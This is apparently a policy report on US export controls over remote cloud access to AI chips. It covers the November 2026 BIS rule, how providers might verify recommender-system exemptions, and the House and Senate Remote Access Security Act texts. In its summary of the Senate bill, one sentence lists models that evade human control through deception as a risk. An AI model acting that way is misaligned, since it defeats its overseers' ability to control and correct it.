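The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The headquarters test already applied to purchases, and a company can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns. BIS argues that such models could help China's armed forces and intelligence agencies to develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. It adds in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on shipments.

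The comparison between renting and buying chips is convincing for training, since nobody can take a model back once the customer has downloaded it. It is weaker for running models, because a provider can switch off a rented chip, while a purchased chip in Hangzhou would keep working. That difference is a reason to review rentals more leniently than purchases, as BIS's case-by-case policy allows.

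BIS has also had to fit the rule to a China policy that has both tightened and loosened. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Since January, however, BIS has been willing to consider sales of the older H200 to buyers inside China. It will now also decide case by case whether a Malaysian data centre may rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company.

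Earlier in the year, Beijing criticised BIS for restating the headquarters test for controls on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the document was more a clarification than a new restriction. § 744.24 would be hard to describe that way, because it gives data centres duties that BIS had said in its own opinions they did not have.

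In the press release, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy, directed the work and wrote the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS issued the rule under its own powers, so outside drafting does not by itself make it invalid. But BIS must now interpret and enforce a text that other agencies wrote, and exporters will bring their questions about linked data centres and earlier rentals to its staff.

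Companies had no formal chance to raise those questions beforehand. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency considers objections. A week earlier, Powers (2026) had warned in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. A long public consultation would have given customers time to sign contracts and move chips before the restrictions began. Without one, providers first saw the definition of a linked data centre three days before they had to apply it.

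Politics may have affected the timing. Shortly before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the coming rule, citing two people familiar with the work, and suggested that it could help the department answer its critics. Megaspeed was in the news at the time, although BIS does not name it as the reason for the rule.

### The first weeks

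Chips already in transit when the rule took effect can complete their journey by 21 December 2026 if they meet BIS's conditions. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send comments. BIS will then have 29 days to read them and make any changes before existing providers need licences, so a correction to the threshold or the aggregation method could easily come too late for those providers.

Customers and providers seem to have changed their behaviour before BIS has had time to punish anyone under the rule. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about ten times the value of Tencent's two reported contracts, though some of the delayed business may still go ahead if providers get licences.

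SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them on chips abroad. This would take advantage of the rule's weakness against divided rentals, but training in China would require chips there. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis found that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, about twenty times the capacity of Oracle's data centre in Batam. If developers can no longer rent large clusters in Malaysia, smuggled chips will be worth more to them, and BIS inspectors will have to spend more time on smuggling, which the agency was already struggling to police.

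## The recommender exemption: how much a provider must see

A provider can count chips to tell whether its Chinese customers have crossed the November 2026 rule's threshold. It may still not know whether it needs a licence, because BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems". These programs choose which products an online shop shows a visitor, or which video a social media app plays next. A provider that wants to use the exemption needs a way to tell that its customer is running a recommender and not training a general AI model on the same chips.

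### What BIS exempted

In its summary of the rule, BIS gives systems "used by online retailers or social media companies" as examples of those exempted, and explains that they "do not pose the same national security threat". Both the examples and the reason concern a system's purpose. But a provider's instruments measure how a program uses the hardware, and two programs with different purposes can use it in the same way.

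BIS's earlier policy on training doesn't help to separate recommenders from other AI models. In May 2025, BIS described training as feeding a model large quantities of data while optimisation algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. That description also covers a shop updating its recommender with last week's purchases.

A provider can't settle the question from the customer's name either. Alibaba runs shopping sites and develops the Qwen language models, and ByteDance runs TikTok's video feed and the chatbot Doubao. Each could truthfully claim the exemption for part of its work.

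BIS's view of the risk is reasonable for a conventional recommender, which can rank products but cannot write software or plan an attack. It is more debatable for social media, because a feed determines which posts people see and BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers the rule addresses. But that danger comes mainly from whoever controls the app, and taking away the company's rented chips in Malaysia would do little to reduce its control.

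A single check when the customer signs up is not enough, because a later change of use can also require a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains. If a customer rents chips for a recommender in January and starts training a language model on them in June, someone may need a licence in June, even though the customer, chips and contract are the same. The law firm also notes that the exemption interacts with the 90-day deadline for existing rentals. A provider that already serves such a customer has until 17 February 2027 to decide whether the customer is exempt.

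Tan warned of the burden of telling low-risk commercial use from high-risk training. Under the November rule, that burden applies only to a small group of customers who are from China or another restricted country, are above the threshold, and for whom the provider wants to claim the exemption. The provider has no reason to look at a Malaysian bank's work, for example. It can also apply for a licence instead of using the exemption. BIS's summary mentions no duty to inspect what customers run.

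### Two customers with 1,000 chips each

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell what type of work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training, and how much computing it has used. The exemption requires a finer distinction, between two kinds of training.

Suppose two companies in Hangzhou each rent 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in Johor. Each company's chips total about 15.8 million units of TPP, a third more than the threshold. One is training a language model, and the other runs a shopping site and retrains its recommender every night. The table shows what a provider would typically observe, from the least intrusive information to the most.

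| Observation | Language model | Conventional recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and bills | 1,000 chips for a year; a large body of text arrives at the start | 1,000 chips for a year; new sales records arrive every day |
| Chip-hours | One job fills the cluster for weeks or months | Similar jobs recur every night |
| Power draw | Near the chips' maximum, with sudden drops | Lower, because the chips often wait for data |
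| Traffic between chips | Large, regular exchanges of updates | Many small requests for rows of a shared table |
| Memory use | Heavy arithmetic on most of what is in memory | Enormous tables, of which each calculation reads very little |
| Code and data | A program that predicts the next word | A program that predicts the next purchase |

The two rental bills would be almost identical, because a customer pays for reserved chips whether or not it uses them. Charges for storage and data transfer are more informative. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or about 60 terabytes of plain text. A shop that records a billion clicks a day, at a kilobyte each, uploads a terabyte every day and downloads an updated model every morning. The provider already measures these flows, so checking them intrudes little on the customer's privacy. They can mislead when a developer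 trains a model on a steady supply of new video, or when either customer stores its data with another company.

Chip-hours measure how many chips a customer used and for how long. By DeepSeek's own figure, training V3 would occupy this cluster for about 116 days. A nightly retraining job, by contrast, usually starts from the previous day's model and finishes by morning. But language model developers also run many short experiments, and the shop may sometimes train a new recommender from scratch. Customers with large reservations often run their own scheduling software, in which case the provider may see only that the machines are busy.

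The firm that runs the building can measure power without touching the servers. Training a language model makes the chips work hard in unison, then pause to exchange results. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that such pauses across tens of thousands of chips could change a data centre's power demand by tens of megawatts at once. The swings would be much smaller with 1,000 H100s, which draw at most about 0.7 megawatts. A meter shows how hard the chips are working, but a weather simulation can work them as hard as training does.

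Traffic between the chips is more distinctive because of how a conventional recommender stores what it has learned. Naumov and colleagues' *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes the standard design at Meta. The model keeps a table containing a list of numbers for each product and user, and looks up the relevant lists for each prediction. For a billion products, with 128 four-byte numbers each, the table takes up 512 gigabytes. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the shop must spread the table over at least seven chips, which constantly request lists from each other.

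The provider can detect this pattern at the network switches from the size and timing of messages, without reading them. But many language models produce a similar pattern. In a "mixture of experts" model such as V3, each token goes to a few specialised parts of the model, which may be on different chips. Every chip then exchanges data with many others, much as in a recommender.

Memory readings help distinguish a mixture-of-experts language model from a conventional recommender, because the language model does far more arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. But the provider needs monitoring software on the customer's machines to get detailed readings, and a customer that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system may not allow it.

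The customer's code and data are the most direct evidence of purpose, but inspecting them also intrudes most on the customer's privacy. Even with access to them, the provider would need engineers who could understand the program, and some assurance that the files it inspected were the ones that ran.

### When the recommender is a language model

These differences are shrinking as companies build recommenders more like language models. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict the next action in a user's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Their recommender had 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Its quality improved predictably with more computing, up to the scale used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

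The Chinese video company Kuaishou has gone in the same direction. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that used 23.7 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed during training. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model. Conventional recommenders use a much smaller share, so a provider relying on power or arithmetic readings could easily mistake Kuaishou's system for a language model.

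*PLUM* (2025) describes how Google went further by adapting existing language models to recommend videos on YouTube. Engineers gave each video a code made of special tokens, continued training the language model on viewing data, and taught it to produce the codes of videos a user might watch. If the shopping company did this in Johor, its power, network and memory readings could be nearly the same as its neighbour's. The daily arrival of sales records might be the only difference the provider could see without inspecting the code and data.

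An adapted model may also keep some of its original abilities, which weakens BIS's reason for the exemption. A conventional recommender cannot help anyone design a weapon, but a language model that recommends shoes might still write computer code when asked. The danger it poses depends on what it can do as well as what the shop uses it for.

An inspector could test whether the finished model is only a recommender by giving it questions that have nothing to do with shopping. A model that can only produce product codes would fail them all. The test needs no access to the training data and reveals little about the model's design. But the customer could submit one model and keep another, so the inspector would still need evidence that the tested model was the one trained on the chips.

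A customer may also run exempt and non-exempt work at the same time. If BIS lets a provider leave exempt chips out of the total, the shopping company needs to use only about 240 of its 1,000 H100s for recommendations to bring the rest down to the threshold. The provider would then have to track which chips ran exempt work. Keeping that work on separate machines would make those chips easier to count.

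### How often a classifier would be wrong

A provider with many customers would want software to sort their work automatically by comparing new readings with those from known programs. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert tested this idea on power readings from a rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Their method could identify particular scientific programs even in noisy conditions, with up to 95 per cent of its alarms correct (precision) and 95 per cent of the targeted programs found (recall).

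Two years later, researchers at MIT released readings from the university's computing cluster, such as chip use, memory, temperature and power, as *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). They invited others to identify neural networks from these readings. The labels distinguished individual designs, including several versions of the same image-recognition network.

Neither test tried to distinguish a shopping recommender from a language model, and neither involved users trying to disguise their work. A customer that knows which readings matter can alter its program to change them, though this usually slows the program down. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that a provider can classify honest customers' work than that it can catch dishonest customers.

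When violations are rare, even software with a low error rate can accuse far more innocent customers than violators. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, ten of whom are secretly training language models, and its software misjudges 5 per cent of customers, guilty or innocent. It would catch nine or ten violators and accuse about 500 innocent customers. If the provider instead checked only 40 customers who claimed the exemption, five of them falsely, it would probably catch four or five violators and wrongly accuse about two customers. A narrow exemption therefore makes monitoring less intrusive and its accusations more reliable.

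Repeating the test every day would remove some chance errors, but an honest shop with an unusual recommender might fail every time. A provider should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to ask questions. Ignoring a failed test would be risky because BIS could treat the result as a warning sign, so providers have a reason to collect as few readings as BIS will tolerate.

### What customers have to lose

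Customers who train AI models have good reasons to keep their work private. Their code may contain methods that took years to develop, and the cloud provider may be a competitor. Google and Alibaba both rent out chips and develop their own models. Withholding the code does not fully protect a customer if chip readings can reveal a network's design, which is the premise of the MIT project. As a provider's software gets better at telling models apart, the provider learns more about its customers' methods.

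Many cloud contracts also restrict inspection. In its standard customer agreement, Amazon Web Services promises not to access customers' content except to provide the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. For an American company, a US licence requirement may fall under the exception for complying with the law. It is less clear whether a Malaysian provider with a similar contract could rely on that exception, which may cover only local law. And if BIS requires a licence but doesn't order anyone to inspect files, a customer could argue that the provider chose to inspect them. Providers can change the terms for new customers, but a customer already on a three-year contract has no duty to accept the new terms.

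Encryption can prevent a provider from inspecting a customer's workload. In the "confidential computing" mode of Nvidia's H100, the system encrypts data on its way to the chip, and the hardware stops the provider's administrators from reading the chip's memory. Nvidia also turns off the chip's detailed performance counters in this mode, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. A provider can still count the chips and measure their power, but it loses the memory readings that best distinguish a conventional recommender from a language model. It could refuse to offer this mode to customers who claim the exemption, but that would leave them with less protection from hackers and dishonest staff.

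European data protection law is a separate obstacle. Suppose the shopping company sells to people in the European Union. Its records of those customers' purchases are personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the company even though it trains its recommender in Johor. Article 28 requires the company's contract with its cloud provider to limit the provider to processing this data on the company's instructions, unless EU law or a member state's law requires otherwise. That exception does not cover an American export rule. A provider that opened the records on its own initiative would break the contract and, if the GDPR applied to it directly, could take on the same legal responsibility for the data as the company.

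The shop could instruct the provider to do the inspection, which would remove part of the problem. But the shop would still need a lawful reason to let someone examine its customers' purchases, and the GDPR limits it to the personal data needed for that purpose. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is not enforceable on its own without a supporting international agreement, although the company may have other lawful grounds for a transfer.

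Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that would break European law. A provider in Frankfurt might therefore have to resist an American request for a customer's source code. Chip counts and power readings cause much less difficulty because the GDPR covers personal data, and these readings rarely identify anyone. Login records are more sensitive because they can show when a named employee was working.

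Governments may also obtain a provider's records for purposes unrelated to export control. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. Chinese customers therefore have reason to fear that a file made for a licensing check will end up with an intelligence agency. A provider can reduce the risk by deleting raw readings soon after it classifies the work, though it must keep enough evidence to defend its decision.

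### Checking a claim without reading the code

The least intrusive check uses public facts. A company that claims to need 1,000 chips for recommendations should have a shop or an app with many users. If it has neither, the provider can reject the claim without looking at the company's work. The check is useless against Alibaba, which has enough shoppers to justify a very large recommender, but it would expose a shell company.

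The provider can then ask the customer for a signed statement that names the product, describes the model and promises notice of any change. As with the statements that chip sellers collect, a convincing lie may protect the provider while the forbidden work continues. The statement is more useful when it includes testable details, such as how often the customer retrains the model, where the data comes from and how many chips each job uses.

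An auditor could compare these details with the provider's meters. In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips supply 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose the shop's records of its recommender jobs account for 650,000 of them. The missing 70,000 equal 97 chips running all month, and at that rate training a model like V3 would take more than three years. The auditor could accept this gap and still be fairly sure that nobody was training a comparable model in the unexplained hours. The remaining risk is that the customer has described some of its jobs falsely.

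To test for that, the auditor could rerun parts of a few randomly chosen jobs. The customer would supply the program, the data and the model saved just before the chosen stretch of training, and the auditor would check whether the rerun produced the next saved model. Small differences are normal because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Repeating 1 per cent of the month's work would take 7,200 chip-hours. The auditor would have to see the code, but could tell the provider only whether the work matched the customer's description.

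The laboratory tests that BIS required in its January 2026 Federal Register rule are a precedent for outside checks, but it is much easier to confirm what a chip is than what someone uses it for. Tan proposes compliance audits for customers whose computing exceeds a threshold, which would keep the number of audits manageable. A Chinese customer might not trust an American auditor with its code, and BIS might not trust a Chinese auditor, so both would have to accept a firm from a third country. China's Data Security Law could also obstruct audits, because it forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval.

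Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one way to verify a customer's work without giving even an auditor the code. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model in its memory. If an inspector later asked about a training run, the developer would have to show that its records matched the fingerprints. The developer could run the comparison on a computer that both sides trusted, so the inspector would receive the result but not the model.

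Confidential computing could support a similar check. The hardware can sign a statement about which software it has loaded (attestation). A customer could load an approved checking program beside its own work that would examine the code and data inside the protected machine and send out only a yes or no. The encryption that shuts the provider out would then help prove the customer's claim. The check depends on the hardware resisting tampering by people with physical access to it, and on the program correctly recognising a recommender, which is difficult when the recommender is itself a language model.

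Such methods are more advanced for finished models than for training. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) tested whether a model's output came from the version its operator had declared. Its method needed only 300 tokens of output to detect almost perfectly when the operator had substituted a compressed version of the model. This would help an inspector confirm which model a shop is running, but not what other models it has trained.

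In a survey of the wider field, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work, including security features in chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. They also warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

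A provider that must decide by February 2027 cannot wait for that research. It can check the customer's claim against the customer's public business, meter the chips and hire an auditor. If it still has doubts, it can apply for a licence, and BIS can make regular audits a condition of the licence. The customer would then have to accept the audits or rent fewer chips, and the provider's other customers would keep their privacy.

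## The Remote Access Security Act and the chips the rule does not reach

BIS can impose audits only on a provider that needs a licence, and a provider that rents out chips in Virginia does not need one. Under the November 2026 rule, renting a chip in Malaysia to a new Chinese customer counts as an in-country transfer, but that term covers only changes within a foreign country. The rule therefore does not cover a new customer for chips located in Virginia, however many the customer rents.

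The Remote Access Security Act (RASA), a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate such rentals by making remote access a controlled activity, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

### Chinese rentals inside the United States

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimates that about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The center thinks ByteDance accounts for most of that share. It expects the company to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers by the end of 2026, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000. Even 10,000 chips would be about 30 times the amount that requires a licence abroad.

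SemiAnalysis expects Chinese spending on computing in US data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of the year, which is hard to reconcile with the center's estimate. At about $27,000 per chip per year, the price in Datasection's Osaka contract, 60,000 chips would cost $1.6 billion a year and 200,000 chips $5.4 billion. SemiAnalysis may be counting commitments over several years, or one of the estimates may be badly wrong.

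Some of these chips may have nothing to do with Chinese AI laboratories. Rogelberg notes that ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's US business, so part of the computing it rents may serve the app's American users.

US officials can get records far more easily in the United States than in Malaysia, because they can serve a court order on a company in Virginia. But a Chinese company breaks no rule by renting chips in the United States or by owning the data centre there, as in CSET's example.

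### What the bill would change

RASA would let the President control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and would extend that law's provisions on licences, penalties and investigations to cover it. Chips in the United States are already subject to the EAR, so BIS could then regulate a Hangzhou developer's remote use of a chip in Virginia.

The bill would not itself forbid any rental. According to Freshfields, BIS would have to write regulations choosing the countries, items and licence requirements. BIS could extend the November rule's threshold to American data centres, set a different one, or do nothing. Until it acted, ByteDance could keep renting in Virginia.

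RASA would also strengthen BIS's position on rentals abroad. When Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania, introduced the Senate version, he said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on American chips remotely (Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Eleven months later, BIS began requiring such a licence. McCormick's claim was too sweeping, because BIS could already attach conditions to licences for shipments, but a provider fighting a penalty under the November rule could still quote it. With RASA in force, BIS would no longer have to argue that a chip can be transferred without being moved.

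### How the House and Senate texts differ

The House passed its version of the *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, in January 2026. The table compares it with the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based there or with an ultimate parent there, and people under those governments' jurisdiction |
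| Means of access | Any network connection | A cloud infrastructure service |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| What the Commerce Secretary must find | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
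| What the President may control | The foreign person's access | The provision of access to that person |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The House text could apply to any item under US jurisdiction, including ordinary office software. A 2024 version of the bill covered only items on the Commerce Control List, which have their own classification numbers and include advanced AI chips. In principle, the House text would let BIS regulate a Brazilian accountant's use of an American spreadsheet program over the internet if the Secretary found that this could pose a serious risk, though no one has proposed such a rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the text as covering online software as well as rented machines, but expects the requirement for a finding to leave some services uncovered.

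Some members may not have noticed how broad the House bill was. Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told the House that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That phrase is in the Senate bill, but the House bill covers every foreign person.

The Senate's risk test could be hard to meet. Its examples include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, automates cyberattacks against many targets, or evades human control through deception. The other examples are offensive hacking and surveillance designed to undermine human rights. Read literally, the test's phrase "has demonstrated" requires evidence that a danger has already appeared, and by the time one appears in a new model, the customer may have downloaded the model.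 The Secretary could probably avoid this problem with a finding about AI chips as a class, based on what earlier models have done. The House's phrase "could pose" would let BIS act on a predicted danger.

The two texts also differ on whom BIS could make responsible. Under the House text, BIS could require the developer in Hangzhou to hold a licence for all its remote computing. This would help with divided rentals, because only the developer knows how much it rents in total from the ten providers. BIS would struggle to fine the developer, but could put it on the Entity List. The Senate text regulates the sale of access, so the duty would normally fall on each provider.

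The Senate version covers only access from outside the United States, so it would not apply if a Chinese developer's engineers logged in from California to chips in Virginia. The House text has no such limit, but it might not cover a Chinese group that rents chips through an American subsidiary, because a company incorporated in the United States is generally not a foreign person under the EAR.

Both versions would use the existing system of licences and penalties. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $812 million for a rental the size of the Osaka contract. The House text also covers access on a "negligent basis", but does not make clear whether the user or the provider must be negligent. If the provider's negligence is enough, a company that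 carelessly failed to ask who its customer was could face a civil penalty. The House specified that this wording does not lower the standard of proof for crimes.

### A service the Senate text would miss

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's definition of a cloud service is too narrow. The definition covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents basic machines and installs its own software, including the operating system. It leaves out "platform as a service", in which the provider manages the machines and the operating system, and the customer supplies programs that run on them.

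Amazon's SageMaker is probably a platform in this sense. A customer uploads a training program and its data and chooses the type and number of chips. Amazon starts the machines, runs the job, saves the finished model and shuts the machines down. The Senate text would cover the rental if the Hangzhou developer rented 1,000 bare H100s from Amazon to train a model, but it might not cover training the same model on the same chips through SageMaker.

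IAPS would add platforms to the definition, including any managed service that lets a customer develop, train, adapt or run an AI model. It would keep the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List. The argument for adding platforms is persuasive, because what the finished model can do doesn't depend on who manages the operating system, and a provider could otherwise move its customers out of BIS's reach by adding management software.

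A third category, "software as a service", includes finished AI models that people use online. In 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. The department relied on controls meant for military intelligence, and IAPS could not tell whether they covered a foreigner who used a model online without receiving its weights. Anthropic shut off access anyway. The House text appears broad enough to give BIS clear power over such use. IAPS advises Congress to set careful limits if it grants this power, and thinks explicit limits might be better than having officials stretch other laws.

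### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 2683 by 51 to 0, and the full House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which had received the Senate version on 17 December 2025. Two Republicans, McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, sponsored the Senate bill.

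Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending at the end of July, and Freshfields suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. As of 9 December 2026, it appears not to have become law. Rogelberg describes renting chips in American data centres as legal and open. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Banking Committee on 17 December.

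This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. If this one does, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that the Democrats control, though the change may not hurt the bill because it has support in both parties. The 2024 version also passed the House and stalled in the Senate.

### The case for the bill

Supporters mostly argue that the rules for renting chips should match the rules for buying them. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who wants to deny China the computing power, told the House that if "you can't buy it", then "you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. But Huang, who wants Chinese developers to depend on American chips, drew the opposite conclusion,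 calling remote access "a feature of the last policy".

Huang's comparison is weakest for chips in the United States, where officials could order a provider to cut off a customer that became dangerous. American policy on sales is also inconsistent. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* pointed to "mixed signals" from a government that had just reopened a route for H200 sales to China while Congress was moving to restrict remote access through the cloud. Making the policy consistent could equally mean letting Chinese companies rent in the United States any chips they are allowed to buy in China.

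Other supporters want certainty about BIS's powers. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and the heads of two other AI policy groups asked Senate leaders for "clear statutory authority" in a joint letter (ARI, 2026). They stressed that the bill creates no new controls of its own. They also cited a CSET study of thousands of AI contracts with China's armed forces, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. A cloud provider would not recognise most of these suppliers as military, which helps to explain why supporters prefer controls based on nationality to a list of military users.

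Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, used his support for the bill partly to criticize President Trump, whose administration had dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. Amo said this left no clear safeguards against remote use of American chips. BIS has since written the November rule, so his complaint now applies mainly to chips in the United States.

Some supporters also see the power as a bargaining tool. Tan explains their argument that China has less reason to make concessions for permission to buy chips while its companies can rent better ones. If Washington could close off rentals, its chip licences would give it more leverage. American negotiators could threaten to use the power even if Washington never used it.

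The amount of computing at stake depends on what else the government does. Rhodium Group estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial* that strict enforcement would raise the American lead in installed computing from six times China's total to twelve times in 2027. But that scenario combines controls on remote access with an end to smuggling and H200 licences. If only 13 per cent of China's remote access is in the United States, ending that access alone would have a much smaller effect. Its main value would be to stop customers from moving from Malaysia to the United States.

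### Objections to giving BIS the power

Industry groups and foreign governments are wary of what Tan calls a "sweeping new statutory authority over a transnational service". IAPS shares part of this worry and warns that a badly drafted bill would give the executive branch broad power over ordinary software services.

American companies could lose business even if BIS never used the power. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) points out that cloud companies have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. A customer in São Paulo choosing a provider for a five-year contract would have to consider whether BIS might restrict the service during that time. The customer might worry less about a provider that owned no American hardware.

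The Senate text avoids much of this objection because it is limited to four countries, and the customer in São Paulo is not from any of them. It also requires the Commerce Department to tell Congress how planned rules would affect American cloud companies, and to publish a report on costs and privacy within a year. The House text has neither the Senate text's country limit nor its ten-year expiry, so a later administration could widen the controls considerably without a new vote.

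### Objections to using it

Someone could support giving BIS the power and still think it would be a mistake to use it now. Tan argues that Washington can use cloud controls as leverage only once, and that using them early would give up influence for a small gain. The November rule already controls large rentals abroad. Only the smaller American share remains, so threatening to control it gives Washington correspondingly less leverage.

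China could also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Tan notes that China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either strict controls or open trade.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, adds in *Beyond Chips* that export controls raise companies' costs and can drive foreign customers to competitors. It sees controls as a way to slow China, not stop it, because Chinese developers adapt to having less computing power. Huang and others in the industry go further, arguing that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Their argument applies to all chip restrictions, including the sales bans in force since 2022. It is weaker as an objection to RASA in particular, because Beijing is already pressing its companies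 to use Chinese chips.

The objection most specific to chips in the United States is that the government would lose a source of intelligence. Tan argues that American agencies might learn about Chinese developers' progress from cloud providers, though the value of this intelligence is uncertain. Even a provider that never inspected a developer's programs could report how many chips the developer used and for how long, which would help an agency estimate the size of the developer's next model.

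Chinese companies know this, so the ones that rent in the United States may be those with the least to hide, and they can encrypt their most sensitive work. If the November rule drives more of them to American data centres, the United States would get better intelligence, but the companies would also get better access to computing. Rhodium Group explored a policy of deliberately sending Chinese customers to large American cloud companies. Under that policy, the American lead in computing would shrink from a peak of seven times China's total in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes itself.

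Short of a ban, BIS could license Chinese customers to rent chips in Virginia on condition that providers report the customer, the number of chips and the dates. That would give the government more systematic information than it gets now and let it refuse the customers that worried it most. Some developers would leave rather than appear in the reports, and the agencies would learn less about them.

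Providers would still have to work out which customers were Chinese, and RASA does not specify how. In *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a supporter of know-your-customer checks argues that providers should verify who uses their machines and report it to the federal government. The Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement in 2024. BIS could use the new power to require such checks for large rentals only, and its agents could inspect the customer files at a data centre in Virginia. RASA would also give BIS a clearer rule to enforce at a data centre in Johor, but no right to enter the building.

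## Singapore and Malaysia: applying a US rule in the host country

Under international law, a state may make rules about conduct abroad if it has a genuine connection to that conduct, as the United States does through the American technology in the chips. But it may not enforce those rules on another state's territory without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A Malaysian operator can therefore sign a contract that breaks US law but not Malaysian law, and the consequences for the operator depend largely on Malaysia's government.

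### Singapore: no duty to enforce, but no tolerance of lies

Singapore's main export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, implements controls that groups of states have agreed on. One such group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty states coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. Its agreed controls do not include the US restrictions on AI chips. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told Parliament that any of 200 countries could issue its own export measures and that Singapore was "not legally obliged to enforce" them. A trading hub that tried to enforce them all would eventually face American and Chinese controls that contradicted each other.

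The government does object to companies that use Singapore as cover. In a circular in April 2025, officials reminded traders that several countries had restricted exports of AI chips (Singapore Customs, *Joint Advisory*, 2025). They added that Singapore did not condone businesses "deliberately using their association with Singapore" to get round such controls (WorldECR, 2025). But the circular didn't make this an offence, so prosecutors have to rely on some other law.

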